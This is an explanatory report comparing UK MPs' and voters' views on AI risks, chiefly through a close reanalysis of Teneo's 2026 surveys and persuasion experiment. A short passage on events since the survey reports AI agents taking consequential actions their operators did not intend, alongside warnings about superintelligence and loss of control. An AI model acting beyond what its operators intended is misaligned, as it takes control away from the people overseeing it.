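# Do MPs and voters agree about the risks of AI, and what happens if they stop agreeing?

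## What does it mean for MPs and voters to agree about AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for computer systems that do work that normally requires human reasoning, from reading a cancer scan to answering questions in a chat window. In Britain, Parliament decides how far to regulate these systems, mainly through the 650 Members of Parliament (MPs) whom voters elect to the House of Commons. MPs and voters can agree about AI in one respect but not another. For example, both may worry about it but want different laws.

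Political scientists call the match between citizens and their representatives congruence. Louwerse and Andeweg (2020) apply the word to the whole chain from voters' preferences, through representatives' preferences, to government policy. They treat congruence as a static measure of how close the two sides are at one moment, which does not show how they got there. MPs may have followed voters, voters may have followed MPs, or both may have read the same alarming news.

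How closely MPs and voters appear to agree also depends on how agreement is measured. Many scholars hold that proportional elections produce a closer match between the views of legislators and citizens than majoritarian elections like Britain's. Golder and Stramski (2010), in *Ideological congruence and electoral institutions*, question this because the answer is likely to change with how scholars define and measure the match. Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, warns against the common practice of reducing each person's views to a single ideology score. The score measures how consistently someone takes the liberal or the conservative side, so a citizen with strong opinions, half of them liberal and half conservative, is scored as a moderate. For a subject such as AI, it is safer to ask both groups the same question about the same policy.

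No legislature matches its voters on everything, so it helps to compare agreement about AI with agreement on other issues. Matsusaka (2025) compared 4,192 recorded votes by American state legislators, on 33 laws in ten states, with majority opinion in the legislators' districts. The votes matched majority opinion 66% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Legislators' own ideology explained their votes better than their constituents' opinions did, and the study found no reliable link between agreement and competitive elections. On this evidence, legislators agree with voters mostly because voters choose people who already think as they do, and much less because legislators fear losing their seats.

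### Four levels of agreement

In the simplest sense, MPs and voters agree about AI if both worry about it. In a typical survey, reported in King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, Deltapoll questioned 2,055 UK adults in June 2026 and found that 52% thought AI had more risks than benefits, up from 48% in October 2023. If a similar share of MPs gave the same answer, the two groups would share little more than a general worry. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of survey research for the Centre for the Governance of AI, note that what people think about a technology differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do. The great majority of the survey questions in their database cover only what people think. They also caution that results depend heavily on the wording and timing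 of the question.

Agreement on priorities is more demanding. MPs and voters may rank the risks of AI differently, with one group most afraid of fraud and the other of unemployment. They may also differ on how much AI matters compared with the cost of living, immigration or the health service. Political scientists use the term salience for how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. A voter can hold a firm opinion on AI regulation and still choose a party because of its plans for hospitals.

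People can agree that AI is risky but disagree about how to respond. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI*, cite American research in which conservatives tended to see AI as risky but opposed regulatory oversight. In their own British survey, they found nearly the reverse, with left and right closer on regulation than on particular uses of AI. When asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 76% of the most left-wing third of respondents chose laws and regulations, compared with 70% of the most right-wing third. On a scale from −3 (all concern) to +3 (all benefit), the left-wing group rated the use of AI to decide who qualifies for welfare at −0.6, while the right-wing group rated it at +0.2. These figures group people by political outlook rather than party, and people who say regulation would make them more comfortable with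 AI are not necessarily demanding it.

MPs and voters also hold beliefs about each other. A perception gap is the difference between what a group thinks and what others believe it thinks. Researchers can measure it by comparing voters' answers to a question with MPs' guesses about those answers. An MP who privately favours an AI law but thinks voters are indifferent has good reason to spend scarce parliamentary time on something else. MPs can misjudge one another too, so asking them what would persuade their colleagues is different from asking what they themselves think.

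### The risks on the pollsters' lists

The risk that comes top in a poll depends partly on the list people choose from. Teneo, a communications consultancy, polled both MPs and the public in early 2026. Its report *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) uses six arguments against AI that its researchers drew from British media and policy debate.

Two of the six items concern safety. One is misuse, meaning harm that people do with AI, and Teneo gives the examples of fraudsters, child abusers and hostile states. The other, which Teneo calls "unpredictable harms", is the argument that AI is developing much faster than the rules for it and may do large-scale or irreversible damage. This is the closest item to loss of control, which means harm from AI systems that act in ways people did not intend and cannot stop, but it is much broader. Someone who merely thinks that regulators are slow could choose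 it without having considered loss of control. The item also does not mention superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds human ability in most fields and the focus of the gravest warnings about loss of control.

The economic arguments are that automation will destroy many middle-income jobs while most of the gains go abroad, and that AI will flood the world with cheap imitations and leave artists, writers and musicians unable to earn a living. Teneo's social arguments cover surveillance through facial recognition by governments and businesses, systems that reproduce prejudice against women and ethnic minorities, and the electricity and other resources that AI consumes.

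Teneo asked people to pick one argument, while Sippy and colleagues let respondents tick as many concerns as they liked for each use of AI. Asking for one answer produces a clear ranking, but it can almost entirely miss a worry that is everyone's second choice. This matters especially for job losses, which Dreksler and colleagues count among the most prominent risks in the public's mind even though most people in Europe and North America do not expect AI to replace them in the next few years.

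### Why matching totals prove little

An invented country has two parties, equal in seats and in supporters. A pollster asks its MPs and voters whether they favour regulating AI. All the figures below are made up.

| | MPs in favour | Voters in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Party A | 90% | 60% |
| Party B | 30% | 60% |
| Whole country | 60% | 60% |

The bottom row shows perfect agreement only because the gaps within the two parties cancel out. Party A's MPs are 30 points more supportive of regulation than their own voters, and Party B's MPs are 30 points less supportive than theirs. The total also doesn't show how much depends on which party wins an election. A law would probably pass if Party A took office but probably not if Party B did, even if voters' views on regulation stayed the same.

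Only 2% of voters in this country name AI as the most important issue. In a sample of 1,000 that is 20 people, and if they resemble everyone else, about 12 of them favour regulation. So Party B's MPs can disregard the majority of their own supporters with almost no electoral risk. The pollster also has not asked what respondents mean by "regulating". The MPs may have in mind a licence for the most powerful systems, and the voters a label on faked videos.

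### Two ways for agreement to break

MPs can come to disagree with voters without the parties coming to disagree with each other, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose that in the same invented country, 60% of each party's MPs and 60% of its voters support regulation at first.

In one scenario, ministers and the opposition become convinced that regulation will reduce investment in the country. Support for regulation falls to 30% among MPs on both sides but stays at 60% among voters. There is still a cross-party consensus, so a change of government would not reverse policy. But MPs no longer agree with the public, and voters who object have no large party to turn to.

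In another version, support rises to 90% among both MPs and voters of Party A and falls to 30% among both groups in Party B. Each party now represents its own supporters, and the national totals still match at 60%, but there is no longer a consensus between the parties.

Polarisation is the growth of such a gap between the supporters or politicians of different parties. *Partisans without Constraint* (Baldassarri and Gelman, 2008) found that, in American surveys from 1972 to 2004, people's opinions on issues became more closely tied to their party, but found little evidence that opinions on different issues became more closely tied to each other. An issue can apparently divide people along party lines without becoming part of a consistent left-wing or right-wing philosophy.

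### How parties compete over an issue

Whether parties divide over AI depends partly on the kind of issue it is. *Spatial Models of Party Competition* (Stokes, 1963) distinguishes valence issues, where nearly everyone wants the same outcome and parties compete over who can deliver it, from position issues, where voters and parties want different things. *Party strategies* (Magyar, Wagner and Zur, 2023) uses the economy as an example. The condition of the economy is a valence issue because all voters prefer a strong economy to a weak one, but whether to strengthen it by raising or cutting taxes is a position issue.

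AI also raises both valence issues and position issues. Hardly anyone favours AI-assisted fraud, but reasonable people differ on whether to prevent it with a new regulator, at some cost to the companies concerned. A debate that begins as a valence issue can therefore become a position issue once somebody proposes a law. Parties can also still compete when they and voters agree. *When Voters and Parties Agree* (Green, 2007) argues that competence had become central to British politics because the major parties and the electorate had converged on the main questions of left and right.

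A party "owns" an issue when voters consider it the most competent party on that issue. *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study* (Petrocik, 1996) predicted that candidates would stress the issues their party owns. It distinguished a lasting reputation, which rests on a party's ties to particular social groups, from a short-term "lease", which a party gains when its opponents preside over a failure. *What Are the Sources of Political Parties' Issue Ownership?* (Stubager and Slothuus, 2012) tested these ideas with a survey of 4,018 Danes after the 2007 election. On most issues, party loyalty had the strongest influence on which party people considered most competent, but judgements of performance and ties to social groups also had independent effects.

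Owning an issue does not guarantee a party votes. Magyar and colleagues note that ownership helps only where the issue is salient and voters think the party is competent, and that merely being associated with the issue may do nothing. In the United States, *Partisanship now trumps political parties' ownership of issues among voters* (Wright, Clifford and Simas, 2022) found that stressing ownership now makes a difference only to independents, because partisans already believe their own side is better on every issue.

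Voters also take their opinions from parties. An elite cue is a signal from a politician or party that supporters use to make up their minds. The standard account is Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his model, people receive political messages to differing degrees, tend to accept those from leaders they trust, and answer pollsters' questions based on whatever comes to mind first. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) conceded that he had overstated the importance of opinions formed this way. Supporters often repeat the party line in surveys but give it little weight when they vote. Politicians also sometimes follow opinions that polls have not yet picked up. Zaller gives the example of President Kennedy, who believed in 1963 that voters would turn him out of office if South Vietnam fell to communism, although polls at the time did not show such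 strong feeling.

Voters take cues from their party most strongly when the parties visibly disagree. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, describes research in which people who heard a lot about party disagreement followed their own party however weak its arguments were, and became more confident in their views. A split among politicians could therefore divide voters who had previously agreed.

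### Parliament, government and the AI Security Institute

Each MP represents one constituency, and the government needs the support of a majority of MPs to pass its laws. Party managers, called whips, tell MPs how to vote. An MP's voting record may therefore reflect the party's position more than the MP's private opinions, which is one reason to survey MPs. Peers, the unelected members of the House of Lords, can amend and delay most bills, but the Commons can usually overrule them.

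Much of Parliament's work on AI happens outside these votes. Select committees are cross-party groups of MPs, peers or both that question ministers and experts and publish recommendations. Ministers reply to the recommendations but do not have to accept them. An MP or peer who is not a minister can also introduce a Private Member's Bill. Few of these bills become law because the government controls most of the Commons timetable, and their sponsors often use them to draw attention to a subject or press ministers to act.

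Teneo observed in May 2026 that responsibility for AI is scattered across government departments, including the Treasury, the Cabinet Office and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The last of these houses the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and Teneo still used the old name in its survey of MPs a year later. Ministers set up the institute in 2023 but gave it no legal power to keep a model off the market.

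## Do MPs and the public worry about the same AI risks?

The best evidence so far suggests that they do. In early 2026 Teneo showed MPs and members of the public the same six arguments against AI, and the two about safety came top in both groups. But only 102 MPs took part, and Teneo asked them which argument would persuade other MPs, whereas it asked the public which drawback of AI was most important.

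### The survey

The polling company Yonder surveyed the MPs in January 2026, and another, FocalData, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,004 adults in February. FocalData also asked 502 people who work in technology to predict what the other two groups would say. Teneo published the results on 10 May 2026 in a report by Steve Van Riel, a former director of policy for the Labour Party, and his colleagues Gemma Cass and Catie Shephard.

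The report advises technology companies on how to win public support for using more AI. *How Improving the NHS and Public Services Can Transform the UK’s Views*, Teneo's press release for the study, calls the company a "global CEO advisory firm". A business that sells research on persuasion benefits when its clients learn that their instincts are poor, and "safety, not jobs" is the sort of finding that would surprise them. The figures may still be sound, but readers need to consider them separately from the headlines.

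The order of the questions may also have affected the public's answers. Before asking about drawbacks, FocalData showed five-sixths of the sample a short text in favour of AI, as part of an experiment on persuasion. One text mentioned hostile states and cyber-defence, and another mentioned strong safeguards, so some people may have had security in mind when they reached the list of drawbacks. Teneo did not publish separate answers for the sixth who were shown no text, so readers cannot check whether the texts made a difference.

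### What each group chose

The table shows the share of each group that chose each argument. The last two columns belong to a calculation explained below.

| Argument against AI | Public | MPs | Public, rescaled | Difference from MPs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable harms | 24% | 29% | 26.4% | 2.6 |
| Fraud and abuse | 22% | 31% | 24.2% | 6.8 |
| Loss of middle-income jobs | 15% | 17% | 16.5% | 0.5 |
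| Damage to creative industries | 13% | 10% | 14.3% | 4.3 |
| Surveillance and bias | 11% | 5% | 12.1% | 7.1 |
| Electricity and other resources | 6% | 8% | 6.6% | 1.4 |
| None of these | 4% | – | – | – |
| Other or don't know | 4% | – | – | – |

Together, the two safety arguments drew 47% of the public and 59% of MPs. The two economic arguments drew 28% and 27%. (Some totals differ by a point from the sum of their parts because of rounding.)

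The technology professionals did not predict this. When they guessed which argument would most turn the public against AI, their most common answer was jobs, at 23%. Only 16% picked unpredictable harms, slightly less than the one in six expected by chance. They also overestimated the argument about surveillance and bias, which 17% of them expected to be the most effective with MPs but only 5% of MPs chose.

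The size of the lead for safety depends on how the answers are grouped. Teneo counted fraud and unpredictable harms as one category, "safety and security", so its 47% is the total for two arguments, while the 15% for jobs is for only one. It is fairer to compare safety with both economic arguments combined, which gives safety a lead of 19 points among the public. If unpredictable harms alone are compared with jobs alone, the lead is 9 points. Both leads are smaller than the 32-point gap between 47% and 15%.

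There is official precedent for grouping fraud with unpredictable harms. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, notes that the government has taken AI safety to cover both accidental and deliberate harm. But the two kinds of harm call for different remedies. A voter who fears phone scams that use cloned voices may want banks and the police to do more, while one who fears losing control of AI may want limits on the companies that build the most advanced models. The press release says that "loss of control" outweighs fears about jobs, but the survey had no item on loss of control, only a much broader one on unpredictable harms.

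The six arguments also leave out the worry that information produced by AI might be inaccurate. In a national survey that DSIT, the science and technology department, ran between November 2025 and March 2026, 74% of respondents were concerned about this. Some people who consider it the main drawback may have chosen "other", but many probably chose the nearest item on the list.

### Measuring the overlap

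A single number can summarise how much MPs and the public differ, namely the share of MPs who would have to change their answers for the two sets of percentages to match. Calculating it takes three steps.

1. Leave out the 8% of the public who chose "none", "other" or "don't know", since the published results for MPs contain no such answers. The six remaining figures add up to 91%, so divide each by 0.91 to bring the total back to 100%. Unpredictable harms, for example, rises from 24% to 26.4%.
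2. For each argument, take the difference between the rescaled figure and the figure for MPs, ignoring whether it is positive or negative. The six differences add up to about 23 points.
3. Halve the total, because every MP who switched from one argument to another would close two gaps at once. The result is about 11 points.

MPs' and the public's answers overlap by about 89%, so about 11% of MPs would have to change their answers for the two distributions to match. If every MP had answered "jobs", the overlap would have been only 16%.

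However, a high overlap is easier to reach than it sounds. If MPs had ignored the arguments and split evenly across all six, they would still have overlapped with the public by 83%, because the public's answers are fairly spread out. Even if the whole House of Commons shared the public's views exactly, a random sample of 102 MPs would, by chance, overlap with the public by only about 92% on average. The actual result is closer to 92% than to 83%, and the survey is too small to show that MPs as a whole differ from the public.

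The public had two ways to avoid choosing an argument and MPs apparently had none, which lowers all the public's figures. Among members of the public who did choose one of the six arguments, about 51% picked a safety argument. Counting only these people also shrinks the gap with MPs on safety, from 12 points to about 8.

Older people's concerns are closer to those of MPs than younger people's are. Applying the same calculation to Teneo's breakdown by age gives an overlap with MPs of 91% for people aged 65 and over, but only 76% for those aged 18 to 24. Among the older group, 57% chose a safety argument, close to the figure for MPs. The younger group split evenly, with 35% choosing a safety argument and 35% an economic one, and damage to the creative industries tied with unpredictable harms as their top concern. Safety therefore only ties for first among the youngest, although the report claims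 it leads in every age group. The report does not give the size of the age groups, but a representative sample of 2,004 would contain only about 200 people aged 18 to 24, so their figures are rough.

Worries also varied somewhat with how often people use AI. Among daily users, 40% chose a safety argument and 17% chose surveillance and bias, compared with 50% and 8% of those who never use it. People who use AI more seem to have a wider spread of concerns, but daily users are probably also younger, and the published figures do not separate the effects of age and AI use.

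### MPs judged their colleagues

The public gave their own opinion on which drawback of AI was most important. Yonder asked the MPs which argument against increasing the use of AI in the UK would be "most persuasive to MPs", so they had to judge what would persuade several hundred other people.

MPs' own fears can differ completely from what they think their colleagues respond to. If 100 MPs all privately feared unemployment most but believed that their colleagues respond to stories about fraud, all 100 would answer "fraud" to Yonder's question. The published chart would then show a Parliament preoccupied with fraud, even though every MP's main worry was unemployment.

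Real MPs are unlikely to be so wrong about each other. People tend to overestimate how much others share their views, which psychologists call the false-consensus effect. Teneo cites it to explain why technology professionals guessed so badly, but it applies equally to MPs. If MPs guessed their colleagues' reactions from their own, their answers are a fair guide to their own views. MPs also spend their working lives finding out what other MPs will support, so they may guess well for reasons unrelated to their own opinions.

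Even an accurate answer would not measure worry, because an argument can persuade people without describing anyone's greatest fear. Fraud is easy to explain to constituents, many of whom have received a scam message. An MP who dislikes facial recognition may suspect that most colleagues want the police to have it, and so choose a different argument. That could account for part of the gap on surveillance and bias, the largest of the six. An MP who fears superintelligence may not regard it as an argument against "increasing the use of AI in the UK", since the danger would come from the companies developing it, most of which are abroad.

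Teneo largely ignores the difference between what worries MPs and which arguments they expect to work on each other. The page with the MPs' answers has the heading "Political concern reflects public concern", and elsewhere the report describes fraud as what politicians were "most worried about". The survey supports a narrower claim, that the arguments MPs expect to work on each other are mostly about the same subjects as the public's own worries. Pollsters can ask MPs about themselves, as YouGov did for Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), in which 44% of MPs said they felt optimistic about AI.

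### What 102 MPs can tell us

A margin of error is a range around a survey result that allows for chance in who was sampled. At the usual 95% confidence level, it is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/n), where n is the number of people who answered. That is about 2 percentage points for 2,004 adults and 9.7 for 102 MPs. But this formula is meant for samples that are tiny compared with the population, and 102 MPs are nearly a sixth of the House of Commons. Multiplying by √((650 − 102)/(650 − 1)), or 0.92, corrects for this and reduces the MPs' margin to about 9 points.

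MPs put fraud two points ahead of unpredictable harms, and the public put them in the opposite order. Neither ranking means much, because a two-point gap is within the margin of error even in the larger public sample. Of the six gaps between MPs and the public, only the one on surveillance and bias looks larger than chance would readily produce, and with six comparisons, one might look that large by luck.

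These margins also assume that every MP was equally likely to take part. But some MPs answer surveys and others never do. Pollsters try to correct for this by weighting, or counting some answers more heavily so that the sample resembles the whole House. Savanta's *Deliberative Democracy Polling* (2026), a survey of 100 MPs on another subject, weighted the MPs by party, region, age, length of service and how marginal their seats were. Teneo says only that its sample broadly reflected the political composition of the Commons.

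The results by party are even less reliable because the sample included only 72 Labour MPs and 21 Conservatives, and the chart excludes those who gave no answer.

| Argument against AI | Labour MPs | Conservative MPs |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable harms | 33% | 35% |
| Fraud and abuse | 21% | 40% |
| Loss of middle-income jobs | 20% | 5% |
| Damage to creative industries | 13% | 5% |
| Electricity and other resources | 9% | 0% |
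| Surveillance and bias | 4% | 15% |

(The chart has no figure for Conservatives on electricity, but their other answers already add up to 100%.)

Every Conservative figure is a multiple of five, which suggests that 20 of the 21 answered and that only one of them, or 5%, chose jobs. If three more had done so, both parties would have been at 20%. Teneo reports that Labour MPs are more concerned about jobs, which would fit the party's history as the political wing of the trade unions, but the survey is very weak evidence for this. It is better evidence that safety arguments came first in both parties, with 54% of Labour MPs and 75% of Conservatives choosing them.

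The order of the top two arguments depends on a handful of MPs. About 30 Labour and Conservative MPs chose unpredictable harms and about 23 chose fraud, yet fraud finished ahead in the full sample, which included only nine MPs from all the other parties. Either nearly all of those nine chose fraud or, more probably, Yonder gave their answers extra weight because the smaller parties hold nearly a fifth of the seats in the Commons. Nine MPs are too few to represent the Liberal Democrats, the Scottish National Party, Reform UK and the Greens.

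The survey also cannot show whether each party's MPs agree with its own voters, because Teneo published the public's worries by age and by use of AI but not by vote.

### Safety or jobs?

The finding that safety worries people more than jobs is hard to reconcile with King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). Opinium surveyed 2,000 UK adults aged 16 and over between 16 and 29 April 2026, two months after FocalData's survey of the public. It also surveyed separate samples of 1,002 young people, 1,000 university students and 506 employers.

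The survey found widespread economic fears. Most of the public (57%) expected AI to eliminate far more jobs than it creates and lead to widespread unemployment. Half thought large job losses would do more harm than an ordinary recession, since workers would still be recovering when better AI systems replaced more of them. And 22% thought jobs would disappear fast enough to cause civil unrest. Among workers, 69% were worried about the economic impact of job losses, though the university's summary rounds this figure up and attributes it to the public as a whole. Employers were nearly as worried, at 63% or 64% (the summary gives both figures).

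These results do not contradict the February survey, because the two surveys asked different questions. In April, King's College London asked about economic worries one at a time, and 57% of people expected widespread unemployment. Its published findings do not rank jobs against fraud or loss of control. In February, FocalData made people choose a single drawback, and 15% chose jobs. If both figures are right and opinion did not shift much in between, at least 42% of people expect widespread unemployment but consider something else the most important drawback of AI.

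One likely reason is that people see unemployment as something that will happen to others, whereas a scam can reach anyone with a telephone. In the April survey, 55% of workers said they were not worried about AI replacing their own job, and 38% said they were.

The wording of the February list may also have lowered the figure for jobs. It mentioned only middle-income jobs, and it tied their loss to the complaint that most of the gains would go abroad. King's College London found that 56% of the public agreed with a prediction by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. It also found that 65% thought the economic benefits would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies. People with these worries would not necessarily have recognised them in an item about middle-income jobs and gains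 going abroad.

A worry can affect what people want even if it isn't their biggest one. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* describes a spring 2024 survey in 11 countries, including the UK. Across the political spectrum, support for strict rules on AI in the workplace was highest when respondents considered a case in which jobs disappeared without extra profit for the firm, and it fell sharply when new jobs appeared alongside the losses. In the April 2026 survey, 53% of the British public supported a tax on companies that replace workers with AI, with the money going to retraining.

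"Safety, not jobs" is therefore a fair summary of what people put first, but they also worry about jobs. The one survey that covers both groups found similar figures on jobs, 17% for MPs and 15% for the public. But nobody seems to have asked MPs whether they expect mass unemployment, so it is unclear whether they share the pessimism that King's College London found.

### Since the survey

Both groups answered the survey before a summer of alarming news about AI. On 7 September 2026 the minister for AI told Parliament about several cases in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had taken consequential actions that their operators did not intend (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute had reported these cases. In the same week, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, one Anthropic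 researcher resigned with a warning about the race to superintelligence, and another, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Andy Burnham, who had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister since the survey, told the Commons that AI posed risks to national security.

These events match the argument about unpredictable harms much more closely than the one about fraud. They might have moved the unpredictable harms argument clearly into first place among MPs, the public or both. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared just after the warnings. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports an Opinium poll from later that month, in which almost one person in four said they had stopped using AI or cut back because of the warnings. The two polls suggest that public worry has grown,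 but neither repeated the list of six arguments, so they don't show whether the order has changed.

As of mid-October 2026, no pollster appears to have asked MPs about the risks of AI since Yonder did so in January. The more recent evidence comes from lists of signatures. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 125 UK lawmakers were backing a campaign for the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. In September, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to support a ban on developing superintelligence. Those totals include unelected peers and count only those who chose to sign. An MP who did not sign may disagree, prefer a different remedy, or not have seen the request.

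## Which arguments about AI persuade voters, and which persuade MPs?

The strongest evidence of persuasion is for the argument that AI will improve public services, especially the NHS. In Teneo's survey, this argument raised support for AI among voters, and MPs expected it to work on their colleagues. The evidence on warnings about AI is weaker because most researchers have asked people how convincing a warning sounds, which does not show whether it changes anyone's mind.

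### The experiment on voters

Teneo tested arguments on the public with a survey experiment, which FocalData built into its February 2026 poll of 2,004 adults. Randomly chosen groups read different texts. The groups should therefore be alike in other ways, so the texts are the likely cause of any large difference in their answers.

1. FocalData randomly split the sample into six groups of 326 to 343 people.
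2. One group, the control group, read nothing. Each of the other five read a different text in favour of AI, between 126 and 144 words long.
3. Everyone then answered the same question: "Overall, do you support or oppose the increasing use of AI in the UK?"
4. Teneo left out the few people who answered "don't know" and compared the share of supporters in each group with the share in the control group.

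Two of the texts were about the economy. One promised that AI would make Britain a global success story, and the other said it would make ordinary people better off by raising productivity and wages. The text on public services described faster diagnosis in the NHS, stronger cyber-defences and less paperwork for nurses and police officers. Another, on everyday life, described AI taking on annoying chores and helping older and disabled people. The fifth reassured readers that clear rules, proper testing and human accountability could manage the risks of AI.

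| Text | Support for more use of AI | Difference from control (points) | 95% interval (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 45.2% | – | – | – |
| Public services | 55.6% | +10.4 | 2.8 to 18.1 | 0.0078 |
| Everyday life | 52.0% | +6.8 | −0.9 to 14.6 | 0.083 |
| Britain as a success story | 47.8% | +2.6 | −5.0 to 10.2 | 0.51 |
| Everyone better off | 45.5% | +0.3 | −7.3 to 8.0 | 0.93 |
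| Reassurance about risks | 45.3% | +0.1 | −7.5 to 7.7 | 0.98 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the text had no effect. The interval is the difference plus or minus its margin of error, which can be calculated from the published counts. For public services, 183 of 329 people supported more use of AI, compared with 146 of 323 in the control group, a difference of 10.4 points. The standard error of this difference is √(0.556 × 0.444/329 + 0.452 × 0.548/323), or 3.9 points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of error of about 7.6 points.

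### Does only one argument work?

Teneo's main finding is that only one argument, about public services, "really changed minds". The evidence that this text worked is fairly good. Its result narrowly passes the Bonferroni correction, a strict allowance for luck that lowers the usual threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 when there are five comparisons. The size of the effect is much less certain. Small experiments tend to exaggerate their best result, because the text with the largest effect has usually had some luck, so the true gain is probably less than 10 points.

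The evidence that the other four texts failed is weak. The everyday life text gained nearly 7 points, and chance could easily explain the 3.6-point gap between it and the public services text (p ≈ 0.36). With around 325 people in each group, the experiment would miss a real gain of five points about three times in four. The success story text, for example, may have raised support by as much as 10 points or lowered it by as much as 5. It would be fairer to conclude that one argument clearly worked and a second may have worked.

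In the control group, which read nothing, supporters of more AI use already led opponents by 45% to 33%. Teneo describes the change in support from 45% to 56% as one from "referendum-losing" to "referendum-winning", but a referendum counts only votes for one side or the other.

It is also unclear which part of the winning text made it persuasive. The study's press release credits the NHS, but the text also mentioned terrorism, hostile states and police time. When FocalData asked the 186 people who had read and liked the text to explain why, 27% mentioned shorter NHS waits and 24% mentioned less administration for frontline staff, while only 6% mentioned public safety. These answers make the NHS the most plausible explanation. Showing one group a text about the NHS alone would be a firmer test.

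The text seems to have increased support for more use of AI among voters of rival parties. Among Labour voters, 67% of those who read it were in favour, compared with 53% of those in the control group. The figures were 53% and 40% for Reform UK voters, and 52% and 47% for Conservatives. Teneo warns that these groups are small, so the smaller gain among Conservatives may be due to chance.

The experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts, because FocalData asked people for their opinion straight after they read a one-sided text and did not survey them again. Participants also didn't read a reply to the argument. In a real campaign, a voter who hears that AI will shorten waiting lists may also hear that it will hand patients' records to American companies.

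### Why didn't reassurance work?

People who read the text on managing AI's risks were no more or less supportive of AI than the control group, though most found the text believable and relevant. On a seven-point scale, 63% rated it as believable (5 or above), almost the same as the 64% for the public services text, and 60% rated it as relevant to them, the highest figure for any of the five texts. People who read the public services text were about 10 points more supportive of AI than those who read the text on managing risks, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

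Asking people which arguments they find convincing can mislead, as Teneo concludes, but the ratings had some value. The public services text also scored well, and the "everyone better off" text, which had no detectable effect, came last for novelty, credibility and relevance.

The most likely explanation is that the reassurance text gives readers no reason to want AI. It first mentions people's concerns, then describes rules and tests that would make AI safer. A reader can agree with all of this and still prefer that Britain use less AI. The text also says there is strong agreement that the most powerful uses of AI need robust regulation, which may have reminded some readers that the regulation is not yet in place.

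The result concerns only one text and one question about using more AI, so it does not show that people don't care about safety. The same text might have changed how much people trust the government on AI, or whether they want a new law, but FocalData's published results do not cover either.

### What MPs expect to work on other MPs

Yonder showed the 102 MPs three lists of six arguments and asked which argument on each list would be "most persuasive to MPs". This was a survey question, not an experiment, and as with the arguments against AI, the MPs were judging what would persuade their colleagues.

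| List | First choice | Second choice | Other four combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic benefits | GDP growth, 33% | Productivity and wages, 17% | 51% |
| Benefits to society | NHS diagnosis and treatments, 64% | Security and cyber-defence, 17% | 21% |
| Reassurance | More jobs augmented than replaced, 33% | Human oversight of decisions, 25% | 42% |

(Rounding takes some totals above 100%.)

MPs did not choose between the NHS argument, which 64% picked, and the economic growth argument, which 33% picked. An MP who considered growth the best argument overall, and the NHS the best of the social arguments, would count towards both figures. All of the 33% could be among the 64%, and the figures do not show which argument they would have put first. The figures therefore do not support the claim in Teneo's summary that the public services argument is the most persuasive among MPs.

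The make-up of the lists also affects the percentages. Only one item on the social list was about health, so everyone who thought of the NHS chose the same answer. The economic list offered growth, productivity, faster research and a British rival to Silicon Valley, which are all versions of the claim that AI will make the country richer. MPs who found the economic case strong could still choose different answers.

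The same problem affects the reassurance list. Teneo concludes that MPs respond more to "long-term fundamentals", such as jobs and human oversight, than to policy. But three items were policies to make AI safer: targeted rules (14%), international cooperation (12%) and the institute now called AISI (10%). Together they drew 36%, slightly more than the single item on jobs. The lead of jobs over human oversight could also be due to chance in a sample of this size.

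It is still surprising that jobs came first, since only 17% of the same MPs had picked job losses as the most persuasive argument against AI. Perhaps MPs think colleagues who worry about jobs are easier to reassure than those who worry about fraud or unpredictable harms. MPs can answer the worry about jobs by pointing out that earlier technologies created new work, as the item they read did.

Voters and MPs seem to respond differently to the argument that AI will bring growth. MPs expected it to be the strongest economic argument with their colleagues, but the success story text, which made much the same case, produced no detectable gain among voters. A minister who has persuaded Parliament that AI will raise GDP may need a quite different argument for the public.

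### How well did the technology industry guess?

FocalData asked 502 technology professionals (504 in the table of statistical tests) to predict the winning answer to six questions about MPs and the public. They did best on the economic list, where 29% correctly picked growth, compared with 17% expected by chance. On the social list, 25% correctly picked the NHS, but 30% picked cyber-defence. Only 18% identified the reassurance about jobs (17% expected by chance), and 21% identified the public services text as the one that would work on the public (20% expected by chance).

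The professionals got an average of 1.3 answers out of six right, compared with about 1.0 for someone choosing at random. Nearly a quarter got none right, and more senior people did slightly worse.

The test was hard because it allowed only one correct answer to each question, even where the evidence barely separates the top two, so anyone who chose the everyday life text scored nothing. The sample also included helpdesk staff, engineers and marketing people, many of whom have no reason to know what MPs think. Professional lobbyists might do better. Companies that rely on their employees' instincts have reason to be cautious, but the result does not show that the industry's lobbying fails.

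### Which warnings persuade the public?

Teneo's experiment did not include any arguments against AI. Teneo asked people to pick the drawback that mattered most to them, but did not measure whether reading about fraud or loss of control would make them less supportive. Other researchers have compared warnings about AI, mostly by asking people to rate them.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly.

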